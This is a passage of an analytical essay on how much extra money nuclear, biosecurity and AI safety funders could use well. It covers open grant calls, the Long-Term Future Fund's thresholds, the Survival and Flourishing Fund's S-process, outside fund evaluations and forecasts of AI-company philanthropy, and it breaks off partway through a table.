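The unfunded $62.6 million is about twice the $30 million a year that Founders Pledge expected the whole nuclear field to have after MacArthur left, and 1.4 times Longview's newer figure of $45 million. But applicants could ask for two years of funding. If they all did, the unfunded amount is $31.3 million a year, and granting it would still enlarge a $45 million field by 70 percent.

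Some applicants had other sources of money. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026), published on the day of the awards, includes 12 grants, worth $5.2 million, that did not come from the call. The Carnegie Endowment received $500,000 this way as well as its $190,000 through the consortium. The call invited training programmes, but none of the consortium's 12 projects is mainly one. Carnegie funded at least three separately. The consortium had also warned that individual members might contact applicants the group had not selected, so the $62.6 million may include projects that one member funded later.

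Applicants had reasons to invent projects or make them bigger. The consortium required proposals to expand or evolve existing work, so a group that only wanted to keep a good programme running had to think of something new. It welcomed several applications from the same institution. If one expert appears in three of them, all three may be good ideas, but the institution might have the staff for only one. The consortium also said it might pay for only part of a project, which gave applicants a reason to ask for more than they needed.

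The word "promising" is an even bigger problem. Longview uses it on a page that invites donors to support its nuclear fund, and doesn't define it there. Since no applicant could request more than $750,000, it would take at least 91 promising proposals to reach $68 million. If the average request matched the average award of about $453,000, there were around 150, or three in every ten applications. That seems like a lot for a funder to consider ready to fund, so "promising" may have meant only that a proposal deserved a closer look.

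The members' spending also suggests caution. The awards came to only about half of the initial $10.2 million. Keeping money for a second call is sensible, but members would have had less reason to wait if they had thought the next few proposals were outstanding. Founders Pledge contributed $40,000 to one project, Inter Mediate's, although its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund had held $7.46 million a few weeks before the announcement. The fund had plans for much of that balance, and other members had already covered projects it might have liked, including New America's. Still, Founders Pledge had cash, a strong interest in the subject and access to every application, so its decision to support only one is probably the best public evidence that much of the $62.6 million was below at least one member's bar.

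Other features of the call make the remainder understate unmet demand. The remainder excludes groups that needed more than $750,000, wanted general support, or didn't apply because they thought their chances were too poor. Longview normally limited overheads to 10 percent of a grant and Carnegie to 15 percent, which may have deterred institutions with higher overheads.

The next table applies invented discounts to the remainder. It assumes every budget covers two years, and it leaves out groups that never applied.

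| | Strict | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfunded promising requests | $62.6 million | $62.6 million | $62.6 million |
| Share that no other funder covers | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Share of those that meet the funding bar | 15% | 50% | 80% |
| Share of those that applicants could staff | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Room over two years | $3.9 million | $20.0 million | $40.6 million |
| Room per year | $2.0 million | $10.0 million | $20.3 million |

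The funding bar has the largest effect. Reducing only the share that clears it in the middle column, from 50 to 15 percent, lowers the room for more funding to $3 million a year.

A second round may not make the estimate much clearer. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) raised the limit to $1 million over three years, with a separate tier for grants of $50,000 to $200,000. If the same number of groups asked for the maximum in both rounds, total requests would rise by a third, but the amount requested per year would fall by 11 percent. Anyone who compared only the totals would think demand had grown.

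The members also became more specific, asking applicants to name the people they hoped to influence and the decisions they expected to change. They gave low priority to general awareness campaigns, meetings with no measurable result, and academic publishing with no plan for its use. The consortium had promised to apply lessons from the first round, so this list probably describes much of what it had rejected. It also asked institutions to be "reasonable" about how many applications they sent.

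The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder, joined the consortium in time to help pay for this round. Proposals were due on 29 May 2026, and the consortium expected to announce decisions in late autumn or winter. It had announced no awards by late November.

### What Coefficient Giving could not find in biosecurity

The nuclear consortium had more proposals than it was willing to fund, whereas Coefficient Giving opened its 2026 biosecurity call because it had money and wanted more proposals. Coefficient Giving said it hoped to spend more, and faster, and that people with exciting ideas were often too slow to ask for money. Applicants had until 11 May to submit no more than 500 words. It listed four priority areas, with examples of projects it might fund in each.

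Transmission suppression means reducing people's exposure to pathogens, mainly through clean air and protective equipment. Coefficient Giving wanted tools that are cheap, quick to deploy and able to cut the number of pathogens people inhale by orders of magnitude. It suggested finding out whether household fabrics could replace the filters in a home-made air cleaner, designing a cheap monitor for the air inside a respirator, and testing whether drug-free nasal sprays reduce the amount of virus in the nose and throat. Most of these projects would help against many pathogens, possibly including mirror bacteria. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them.

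Coefficient Giving sought proposals for safeguards on AI and biotechnology that would make it harder for terrorists, states or AI agents to acquire biological weapons. One suggestion was an organisation that would regularly test whether a well-resourced group could get past AI companies' protections. Another was to study whether AI models help experts work on new and dangerous pathogens, since recent studies had looked at novices. Coefficient Giving wanted evaluations credible enough that a bad result would "unambiguously prompt action". It also wanted better screening of synthetic DNA orders, and data on how quickly freely downloadable models are catching up on the relevant skills.

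The policy area included advocacy for government stockpiles of reusable respirators, for laws that require DNA companies to screen orders and check customers, and for international agreement to prevent the development of mirror life. Field-building covered training and recruitment, including a university fellowship to bring computational biologists into biosecurity and a programme to match co-founders, as well as a series of investigative articles.

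These examples suggest that Coefficient Giving would have funded a good version of each project and had not seen enough of them. They don't show how much money the field could use, because they are hypothetical and have no budgets. Many of the projects also lack a team. An extra million dollars from another donor would not produce a respirator monitor if nobody competent wanted to build one. The money might help if it paid someone to leave a job and work out a plan, though Coefficient Giving also funds such career changes.

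Other donors may find more room in the areas that Coefficient Giving placed outside its core priorities. These include far-UVC light, genetic sequencing to detect unfamiliar pathogens, rapid diagnostics, medical countermeasures that work against many pathogens, protection of the food supply, and intelligence on potential attackers. Coefficient Giving said it was much less likely to fund this work, so a gift from another donor is less likely to replace money it would have given. It did not explain why it ranked these areas lower, but it may have had good reasons.

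Specialists disagree about at least two of these areas, germicidal light and sequencing. Founders Pledge's biosecurity guide lists both as worth funding. Blueprint Biosecurity, a Coefficient Giving grantee that develops protective technologies, issued its own call for ways to detect known and novel pathogens in sequencing data. Work that is a low priority for the largest funder may therefore still have other funders.

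Coefficient Giving hasn't published the number of applications or awards. It planned to reply to all applicants by the end of June and then investigate selected projects for one to two months. By early September, its biosecurity grants had exceeded its forecast for the year. The call may be one reason, but a few large grants unrelated to the call could also explain the increase over the forecast.

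Coefficient Giving now says on the call's page that it will hold later proposals to a high bar and won't answer all of them. It may have found enough good projects through the call, or its staff may just not have time to read a steady flow of emails. The second explanation fits what Coefficient Giving has said elsewhere about staff time.

### The Alignment Project in AI safety

An AI safety call run by the UK government's AI Security Institute has much better published data. The Alignment Project offered researchers £50,000 to £1 million, along with computing power and expert advice. AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports these results from its first round, which opened in July 2025:

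| Stage | Applications | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|
| Received | More than 800 | 100% |
| Shortlisted | 101 | About 13% |
| Funded | 60 | About 7.5% |

The 60 projects shared £27 million, an average of £450,000. If the 740 or so unsuccessful applicants had each asked for the average, the unfunded total would be £333 million. The 41 of them that reached the shortlist would account for about £18 million of that. A fundraiser could call either figure unmet demand, though the larger is 18 times the smaller.

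The smaller figure is much closer to room for more funding. Shortlisted applicants worked with the institute on their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers then assessed full proposals. The first round of review was much quicker. AI Security Institute's *How to apply* lists a planned deadline of 10 September and first-stage results on 17 September. On that schedule, the institute would have had to assess about 160 applications each working day. It was probably right on average to reject the other 700, but it could easily have missed some good ones.

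The institute started the round with just over £15 million, and new partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, brought the total to £27 million. At the average grant size, £15 million would have paid for 33 projects, so the additional £12 million paid for roughly 27 more. The institute evidently had a use for the extra money, although it may have accepted weaker proposals to spend it. It is unclear whether it stopped at 60 projects because the money ran out or because the other 41 were not good enough.

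A low success rate is weaker evidence of unmet demand than it seems. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that an earlier programme on AI's risks to society received over 300 applications for 20 grants of up to £200,000. Slightly under 7 percent of applicants succeeded, almost the same share as in the later Alignment Project, which had at least six times as much money. The two calls covered different subjects, but larger and better-publicised programmes tend to attract more applicants. If the number of applicants grows along with the budget, a funder can spend several times as much and still reject nine in ten.

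When the AI Security Institute announced the awards, it expected to open another round in summer 2026. It now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely that year. Unsuccessful applicants probably can't reapply in 2026, but they can approach Coefficient Giving and other AI safety funders, whose budgets have grown substantially since the first round opened.

### What funders would need to learn from rejected applicants

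A funder could make a count of rejected proposals far more useful by publishing each request, its length in years and its reviewers' scores, without naming applicants. It would also need to mark which proposals it would have funded with another $1 million, $5 million or $20 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does something similar with its lists of further opportunities. The nuclear consortium has published a report on who applied, what they proposed and how it chose among them. Other funders could at least do the same.

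Scores can't show what would have happened without the money. The AI Security Institute tried to address this in another programme, its Challenge Fund, by asking for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". That is the right thing to ask about, but applicants know which answer will help them get funding, as GiveWell found in its first year.

Funders would do better to ask rejected applicants a year later, when they have less reason to please the funder. They could ask whether the project went ahead, who paid for it, whether it shrank, and what the team did instead if it didn't happen. A project that another funder paid for in full leaves no gap, while one that went ahead at half size leaves a smaller gap than its original budget suggests. If the team moved to equally useful work, little was lost. Funders should also ask successful applicants whether they hired the staff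 they had budgeted for, since unspent grants would suggest that the field was short of staff.

The Alignment Project's 41 near misses would be a good group to start with, because reviewers have already examined their full proposals. At the average grant size, funding all of them would cost about £18 million. If 30 of them had gone ahead in full with other money, the remaining 11 would cost about £5 million, and only those that met the funding bar would count as room for more funding.

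## Fund managers' rankings of the next grant and outside reviews of them

The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have both published rankings of the grants they would make with more money, so donors can decide whether those grants are worth funding. Longview Philanthropy also ranks its options, but mostly in private. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to give more and recommends where to give, has reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund and one of Longview's funds.

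### The Long-Term Future Fund's moving bar

At the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, one manager took charge of each application and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund made the grant if the average was above its threshold. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. It approved 30 percent of applications, a far higher share than the open calls in nuclear security and AI safety did.

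The Long-Term Future Fund's threshold was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 from then until July 2023. It then rose to 2.9, because donations had fallen while applications had grown in number and quality. In August 2023, the fund was trying to raise $5 million for the next six months and published examples of what it would fund at five levels of income.

Caleb Parikh, who worked at the fund, ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs from the top down. He and his colleague Linch Zhang then picked applications at random from each budget band, and Zhang combined them into fictional grants to protect the applicants. Each row of the table lists grants that the fund would probably not have made with the income in the row above.

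| Income over six months | Threshold | Examples of added grants |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | $55,000 for a year's research on how advanced AI models fail; $4,000 for an expert to spend three weeks with a biosecurity group |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a year's work on understanding the insides of AI models; $7,500 to help a physics student move into AI safety |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for nine months' work on safety tests; $15,000 to send materials engineers to a conference on biological risk |
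| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $58,000 for communications training; $85,000 for a researcher whose earlier grant had produced little |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | $75,000 for a master's degree in conflict and security; $2,000 to present a paper that the managers didn't think had much impact |

The fund had about $1 million in reserves and firm promises, so its six-month funding gap was about $4 million at a threshold of 2.5 and $6.5 million at 2.0. These figures are more informative than the unfunded totals from open calls because they come with a stated threshold and examples above and below it. But they depend on which applications the fund happened to receive. The threshold was also 2.0 before November 2022, yet the fund never spent as much as $7.5 million in six months because too few applications were good enough.

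The scores are less useful for estimating how quickly the value of each additional dollar falls. Managers mainly used them to judge how likely an application was to pass the threshold, and scored applications that were clearly above or below it less carefully. A grant that scored 4 was not necessarily twice as good as one that scored 2. Donors could see which grants came next, but could not calculate how much worse those grants were or compare a 2.5 at this fund with another funder's bar.

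Zhang's description of a typical borderline case is more useful than the numbers. A recent graduate of a leading university wants money to do independent research, or to take a course and read about catastrophic risks before changing career. The applicant shows interest and some ability but nothing exceptional, and the managers don't find the proposal compelling, though a mentor may be excited about it. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would fall slightly below the 2.5 threshold and just above 2.0. A donor who preferred not to fund many such applicants had good reason to think the fund's room for more funding was less than $6.5 million.

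One reader suggested giving large grants a higher chance of being chosen as examples than small ones, because donors care about where their dollars go. The difference in chances could be considerable, since the reader put the fund's 5th and 95th percentile grants at $2,000 and $169,000. If every grant has the same chance, small travel grants make up a larger share of the list than of the budget.

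*The Grant Decision Boundary*, a later list from the Long-Term Future Fund that was online by December 2024, contains nine fictionalised grants close to the funding threshold, worth $566,000 in total. Two of them, worth $145,000, were for biosecurity. The larger would have paid $105,000 for ten months' work on technical standards for screening DNA orders. The fund told donors that new money would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. It didn't mark which of the nine it had accepted, and a reader complained that this made it hard to tell where the threshold was.

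### How the S-process divides money

In the S-process of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), evaluators draw a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the first dollar would do and how the value of further dollars falls. The funder draws a similar curve for each evaluator, showing how much he values letting that person direct the first dollar and each further dollar. The "S" stands for simulation, and *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* credits Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka with developing the process.

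The algorithm then distributes the money in small steps. At each step, it selects the evaluator whom the funder values most at that point and gives money to the applicant that evaluator ranks highest, given what every applicant has received so far.

Suppose a funder with $100,000 has two evaluators, Ana and Ben, and three applicants: a lab, an institute and a school. The table gives invented values for the first, second and third $20,000 to each applicant. Neither evaluator sees value in giving any one applicant more than $60,000.

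| Applicant | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | 10, 8, 4 | 8, 6, 4 |
| Institute | 5, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 1 |
| School | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 3 |

The funder trusts Ana slightly more. He assigns values of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 to letting her direct successive steps of $20,000, and 9, 5, 3 and 1 to Ben's steps. The first five steps use up the $100,000.

| Step | Funder's value for Ana's next step | Funder's value for Ben's next step | Who directs the money | Where it goes |
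|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | Ana | Lab |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | Ben | School |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | Ana | Lab |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | Ana | Institute |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Ben | School |
| 6 (extra money) | 4 | 3 | Ana | Lab |
| 7 (extra money) | 2 | 3 | Ben | School |

The lab and the school receive $40,000 each, and the institute receives $20,000. In step 4, Ana chooses the institute because she values its first $20,000 at 5 and the lab's third $20,000 at 4. The algorithm never compares Ana's numbers with Ben's, so evaluators can't direct more money by giving everyone high marks.

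The school receives $40,000 even though Ana thinks it is worthless. If the funder had averaged the two evaluators' values and funded the five best steps, the school would have received $20,000 and the lab $60,000. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* says the process intentionally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everybody likes. This helps unusual ideas get funded despite a committee's caution, but it offers less protection against one evaluator's mistake. If the funder had relied on Ana alone, the school would have received nothing, and the results would not have shown that it had a gap.

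Steps 6 and 7 show how the process can estimate room for more funding. An extra $20,000 would all go to the lab. An extra $40,000 would give the lab and the school $20,000 each, and the institute nothing more.

In a real round, the evaluators discuss the applications and change their curves as they learn from each other. The funder can adjust his curves too, and he makes the final decision on every grant.

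### The 2025 list of further opportunities

The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran those extra steps to produce its 2025 list of what applicants would have received if the budget had been $5 million or $15 million larger. The $15 million column includes the $5 million column, so adding them would count the first $5 million twice.

The table gives some of the entries.

| Organisation | Main work | With $5 million more | With $15 million more |
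|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biosecurity | $780,000 | $950,000 |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | AI safety | $360,000 | $510,000 |
| FAR.AI | AI safety research | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| METR | Testing what AI systems can do | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| Timaeus | AI alignment research | $100,000 | $450,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | AI policy advocacy | $90,000 | $840,000 |
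| Palisade Research | Demonstrating AI risks | $40,000 | $460,000 |

The first $5 million would have given SecureBio 82 percent of its larger amount, and METR 18 percent of its own. So these evaluators considered SecureBio's gap more urgent, while METR could use money further down the list. None of the charities that would have received the money specialises in nuclear weapons, although some pass money on to separate projects. The nuclear field may still have had a gap, because evaluators can rank only the applications they consider.

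The Survival and Flourishing Fund left out further grants that were both under $100,000 and under a tenth of the organisation's basic request. The omitted amounts are small compared with the published ones, which total $4.85 million and $14.2 million.

The column for the larger budget is less reliable. For the first $5 million, the fund used the curves Tallinn had already drawn for each evaluator. Those curves didn't extend to the other $10 million, so the fund divided it among the evaluators in proportions derived from the curves. An organisation's amount could therefore jump because an evaluator who favoured it gained a larger share of the hypothetical budget. The evaluators may also have thought less carefully about money they didn't expect anyone to have.

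The list also reflects funding needs in 2025. Timaeus has since merged into the well-funded Resolution, so donors no longer need to fill its $450,000 gap. A donor using the list in late 2026 would have to ask each organisation what had changed, but that would still be much easier than starting without a list.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in 2026, uses the same basic process and may produce a standing version of this list. It is open to many funders, who can withdraw until they lock in their choices at the end of a round. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations by about 22 October and another round every three months.

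Every evaluator submits a "funding order", the order in which they would spend money if they were the only funder. Habryka asks them to extend it well beyond their likely budget. The list should then show what each evaluator would support next at almost any level of income, without a separate simulation. By default, though, only other evaluators and funders on the platform can see it.

Funders can rank projects themselves or defer to evaluators. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the amount both are willing to give in proportion to their total budgets. For example, if a funder with $3 million wants to give a project up to $100,000 and a funder with $1 million wants to give it up to $150,000, the larger funder pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the smaller one pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000.

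This rule addresses what *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, an announcement of an earlier grant round, calls "donor-chicken". Each donor waits to see whether another will pay first, and the applicant may be unable to plan for months. When donors split the cost, they have much less reason to wait.

It also changes what a donor's money achieves. If a new donor helps fund a popular project, the others pay less for it and fund the next projects on their own lists. In the example, the smaller funder's contribution saves the larger one $25,000. The effect of that $25,000 is whatever the larger funder supports next, which may be something the smaller funder dislikes. Only the last $50,000 is certain to be extra money for the project they share.

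Habryka has changed several other parts of the process. Evaluators no longer have to look at every application, so they can stick to subjects they know. This may suit a biosecurity specialist better, but a project could go unfunded because no evaluator chose to read about it. Habryka also wants evaluators to judge a matching pledge like any other evidence about a grant.

Funders still need time to choose whom to trust. Habryka suggests two or three hours for funders who already have an evaluator, about ten hours for those who need to find one, and 50 hours for those who want to choose projects themselves. These figures help explain why many donors rely on someone else's ranking.

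### What Longview does with the next dollar

Longview's answer to the same question was much less specific. It told donors that extra money for its Emerging Challenges Fund would go to organisations it investigated in 2026, and referred them to its past grants as a guide. It did not publish a ranking or a list of grants it had nearly made. Donors therefore had to rely on Longview's future judgement and could not see how good the next grant would be.

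In 2024, Longview Philanthropy used the fund to give $733,000 to six European civil society groups that worked on the EU's AI Act. It gave $150,000 to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in government, and the same amount to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for advice on biosecurity and AI. Two nuclear grants, to the Council on Strategic Risks and Pacific Forum, totaled $260,000. The six grants made in 2025 were mostly about AI, so the 2024 grants would have been a poor guide to that year's split between fields.

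Longview has since decided to close the fund after a final round in late 2026. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* attributes the closure to the time and attention needed to run a public fund covering several causes, and to Longview being better suited to advising major donors. The closure is therefore not evidence that good grants had run out.

Longview's main AI option for people giving more than $100,000 is the Frontier AI Fund. The fund is private, so outsiders can't judge how its marginal grants compare with those of other funders. According to Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, it raised $13 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months. If those figures are right, it spent about 85 percent of its money, at an average of more than $600,000 per organisation. That pace suggests the managers had plenty of grants they wanted to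 make, but it doesn't show how good the last one was.

In a discussion of Longview's appeal, one commenter endorsed the Frontier AI Fund and expected it to make valuable marginal grants to AI safety charities. The commenter declined to endorse Longview's Digital Sentience Fund, which supports work on whether AI systems might have morally important experiences. The commenter feared that general field-building would draw people into questions about today's AI systems, and thought the important question was what kinds of minds would exist in the far future.

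The fund's manager replied that he shared the long-term goal and thought broad research and field-building were among the best ways to reach it. The commenter then conceded that there might be no great grants available by the commenter's own standards. So the two could agree on what each applicant would do with the money and still disagree about whether the fund had any room for more funding.

### What Giving What We Can checked

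Few donors can examine a fund's private reasoning, so Giving What We Can tries to do it for them. In 2023, it evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund, then called the Longtermism Fund. It spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and discussion.

Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, reports that he and his colleagues had partial access to private information on all the fund's grants and could read almost the full internal case for several of them. They also looked at the reasoning behind six of Longview's other grants or investigations, its questionnaires for applicants, and a list of its advisers.

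The researchers liked most of what they found. Longview usually considered what would happen without its money, consulted well-qualified advisers, and set out the case for and against a grant. In one example, public information showed that a grantee had done at least as well as Longview had forecast. In another, the researchers found no significant gaps in the argument, though they lacked the technical background to check most of its main premises.

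The reservations are more relevant to room for more funding. Longview had no common measure of how much good a grant did, and no defined funding bar. It ranked the options informally and funded the best ones. Longview argued that maintaining a formal bar would take a lot of work, and that with so few grants it could compare them directly. Townsend came to think this might be the right choice for Longview. The approach is reasonable for choosing among a dozen grants, but without a bar Longview can't tell an outsider how much money it could use at a given standard.

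The researchers also saw only one case in which Longview had examined a proposal thoroughly and then rejected it. To check a fund's bar for making grants, a reviewer needs to see both accepted and rejected proposals, because a set of good accepted proposals could come from a fund with many more like them or from one that had almost run out of them. At least one investigation had very little discussion of how large the grant should be, which is the question of room for more funding applied to a single grant.

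Townsend expected both funds to have room for more funding because each had shown that it could give away millions of dollars a year and seemed able to give more. This is a fair reason to think that the funds could handle a modest donation, but it is little evidence of how far the value of a grant would fall as they gave more.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them. Its main weaknesses were that it recorded little of its reasoning for grants and replied slowly to applicants, largely because it had struggled to keep up with a surge in applications. The managers' capacity to handle applications is a limit on room for more funding that the table of income levels leaves out. With twice the money and the same managers, the fund might have made worse decisions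 or kept applicants waiting even longer.

Giving What We Can recommended both funds and split its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. It found no clear reason to prefer one to the other and knew of no clearly better option, though it had not yet evaluated Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund.

The researchers did see one difference in counterfactual impact, which was that a gift to the Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to pay for something nobody else would have funded. Many of the Emerging Challenges Fund's grants replaced money from Longview's major donors or from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Townsend didn't treat this as a fault, since those donors might spend the savings well. But anyone judging the fund should look at Longview's whole portfolio as well as the handful of grants in its public report.

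For nearly three years, the recommendations relied on reviews that took a few days in 2023. Over that period, AI safety funding grew enormously and other grantmakers began funding work in the Long-Term Future Fund's area. Giving What We Can's *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) listed re-evaluating both funds among the next priorities, but both funds announced their closure before that happened.

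Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund has had no such review. Giving What We Can used to list the fund because Longview managed it, but after the 2023 evaluations it kept only funds whose grantmaking it had examined. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* explains that the organization removed the nuclear fund because it had not yet examined the fund's grantmaking, so the removal is not evidence against the fund. Donors can still give to it through Giving What We Can's website.

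According to Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund*, the organization is evaluating the nuclear fund in 2026, partly because it needs somewhere to send its own donors' money. If it decides to rely on the nuclear fund, it will recommend the fund to donors directly. The evaluation could be more useful than the earlier ones if the evaluators look at the proposals Longview called promising in the nuclear consortium's first round and ask which of them the fund would support next.

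### Who benefits from a large gap

The people who rank the next grants are usually also raising money to pay for them. The Long-Term Future Fund published its income levels during a fundraising campaign and warned that its bar would rise again if donors didn't give. Its managers had chosen the applications, scored them and written the fictional examples. Even honest managers could be biased, because people who have spent years finding small projects are likely to think them valuable.

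The fund took some steps against its own interest. It showed donors weak grants as well as strong ones, and told them to give elsewhere if they knew of a better use for the next dollar. It also raised money for its running costs separately, so donations to the fund went entirely to grantees. Managers still had a stake in its fundraising, since the fund expected many of them to quit if it had only $100,000 to spend in six months.

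Open Philanthropy was adding $2 to the fund for every $1 that others gave. Many appeals simply advertise such a match, but the fund also explained how it should affect a donor's decision about giving elsewhere. If Open Philanthropy's $2 would otherwise have achieved nothing, a donor's dollar put $3 of useful money into the fund, so a rival charity had to be three times as good to compete. The rival only had to be slightly better if Open Philanthropy would have spent the $2 equally well elsewhere. The fund left donors to choose a multiplier between one and three.

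Longview is less careful in its description of the nuclear field, which Giving What We Can reproduces for donors. It says that the exit of the largest funder, the MacArthur Foundation, cut the field's funding in half. That fits two of the counts of MacArthur's share, but the share is about a third by Toma's figures. Longview's claim is defensible on some of the data, but it relies on the estimate that makes the gap look largest.

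The Survival and Flourishing Fund had less to gain from its 2025 list, which sends donors straight to the charities. At Lightcone Commons, evaluators earn 2 percent of any money funders direct through them, and the platform charges another 3 percent. On a $20 million round, the full fees would be $400,000 for evaluators and $600,000 for the platform, although large funders pay lower rates. An evaluator therefore earns more by persuading funders that grants far down the list are still good.

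Funders have some protection against this. They can read almost all the evaluations before committing money, watch evaluators argue with each other, and give less if they remain unconvinced. The fee also pays for work that volunteers might not do. But the platform makes critical engagement optional, so the evaluator's lower-ranked choices may go unchallenged.

The Long-Term Future Fund's last major decision was to send about $2 million of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons. This created a more direct conflict of interest, because Habryka was a manager of the fund and had founded the platform. Lightcone agreed to waive its fees on this money, about $100,000 at the full rate. The fund presented the waiver as a way to avoid any appearance of a conflict.

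One commenter welcomed the waiver but thought it did not address the larger problem of bias in where the money goes. In such a small field, many grantees will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. A public record of evaluators' ties to applicants would help donors far more than a fee waiver, particularly when one enthusiastic evaluator can get a project funded.

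Outside reviewers also have conflicts of interest. Giving What We Can had started the Emerging Challenges Fund, asked Longview to run it, and written its public reports. Both organizations were also part of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. Townsend disclosed all this near the start of his evaluation, and Giving What We Can gave up its role in the fund's communications partway through the evaluation. He also admitted that Giving What We Can's reports had left out downsides that Longview discussed internally, so donors who read only those reports would have seen a more one-sided case than the grantmakers did.

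A similar problem affects the Transformative AI Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund's successor. Giving What We Can says in *Effective Altruism Funds* that it has not evaluated the new fund and will probably do so in early 2027, once there are grants to review. For now, it considers the seed grant a positive sign, since the old managers could have granted that money themselves. But the manager who announced the grant also planned to advise the new fund, so his support is weaker evidence than a similar grant from an uninvolved funder.

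## Forecasts of new money and what would limit its use

A ranking of the next grants goes out of date if other donors are about to fund them. That is a real possibility in late 2026, because the founders and staff of AI companies have promised to give away a great deal of money. A small AI safety group's room for more funding therefore depends on a forecast of whether that money will reach it. If a newly rich employee of an AI company would have funded the group in 2027, a gift now mostly brings the work forward by a year. If that money never comes, the work may not happen without the gift.

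Forecasts already affect how much funders give. EA Funds points out that Coefficient Giving added $825 million to its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations, mostly because it expected Good Ventures and other funders to give more in the future.

### Ransohoff's projection

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, published a widely shared forecast in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). Ransohoff estimated that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to "intended" philanthropic spending, meaning what donors would like to give if they found enough worth funding.

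Ransohoff added up three pools of money. The first was the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI. The second was the 80 percent of their wealth that the seven co-founders of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, had pledged to give away. She assumed that they owned 13 percent of the company. The third was giving by Anthropic's employees, whose gifts of shares the company matches. For this pool, she started from an estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion in donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors their tax deduction immediately and let them choose charities later. That estimate assumed Anthropic was worth $350 billion. At its May 2026 value of $900 billion, the range would be $51 billion to $103 billion. She used $60 billion.

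The pools came to about $370 billion. Ransohoff assumed the donors would want to spend 10 percent a year, or $37 billion. For the upper figure, she doubled both companies' valuations and raised the rate to 15 percent. That gives $111 billion, which she described as closer to $100 billion.

Ransohoff's inputs changed within six months. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) put the founders' combined stake at about 10 percent. Anthropic had also given 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, which has no timetable for spending them. The last column of the table applies her method to the later figures, using Anthropic's share price on 23 November and the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking from investors.

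| Pool | Ransohoff, May 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $325 billion |
| Anthropic's founders | $90 billion | $118 billion |
| Anthropic's employees, with company match | $60 billion | $70 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | | $74 billion |
| Total | $370 billion | $587 billion |
| 10 percent a year | $37 billion | $59 billion |

The later total is larger, but it could shrink quickly. According to *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026), prospective investors valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, and some were considering $1.1 trillion a few weeks later. The estimate in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) is based on the last private share price. At the public offering price a month later, the same pledge was worth $112 billion. *'Voluntary,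 revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) calculates that Anthropic's other charitable commitments lost $12 billion in value between the Thursday of the listing and the following Monday. That is more than six times what Manifund expects all AI safety funders to give in 2026.

### How much might arrive

The rate of spending matters even more than the share price. Ransohoff considered 10 percent a year conservative, because foundations pay out an average of 5 to 9 percent of their assets a year and donor-advised funds pay out 20 to 25 percent. Sceptics look instead at how much rich people have given in the past. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes Nick Allardice, who runs the anti-poverty charity GiveDirectly, as saying that the ultra-wealthy usually give about 1.2 percent of their assets a year. At that rate, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce only $4.4 billion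 a year.

But the 1.2 percent rate describes people who still own their wealth, as Anthropic's founders do, so it doesn't fit the whole sum. The OpenAI Foundation's shares already belong to a charity, and money in a donor-advised fund can't go back to the donor. The next table uses Ransohoff's valuations and applies a suitable rate to each pool.

| Pool | Assets | Rate | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|
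| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | 5% | $11.0 billion |
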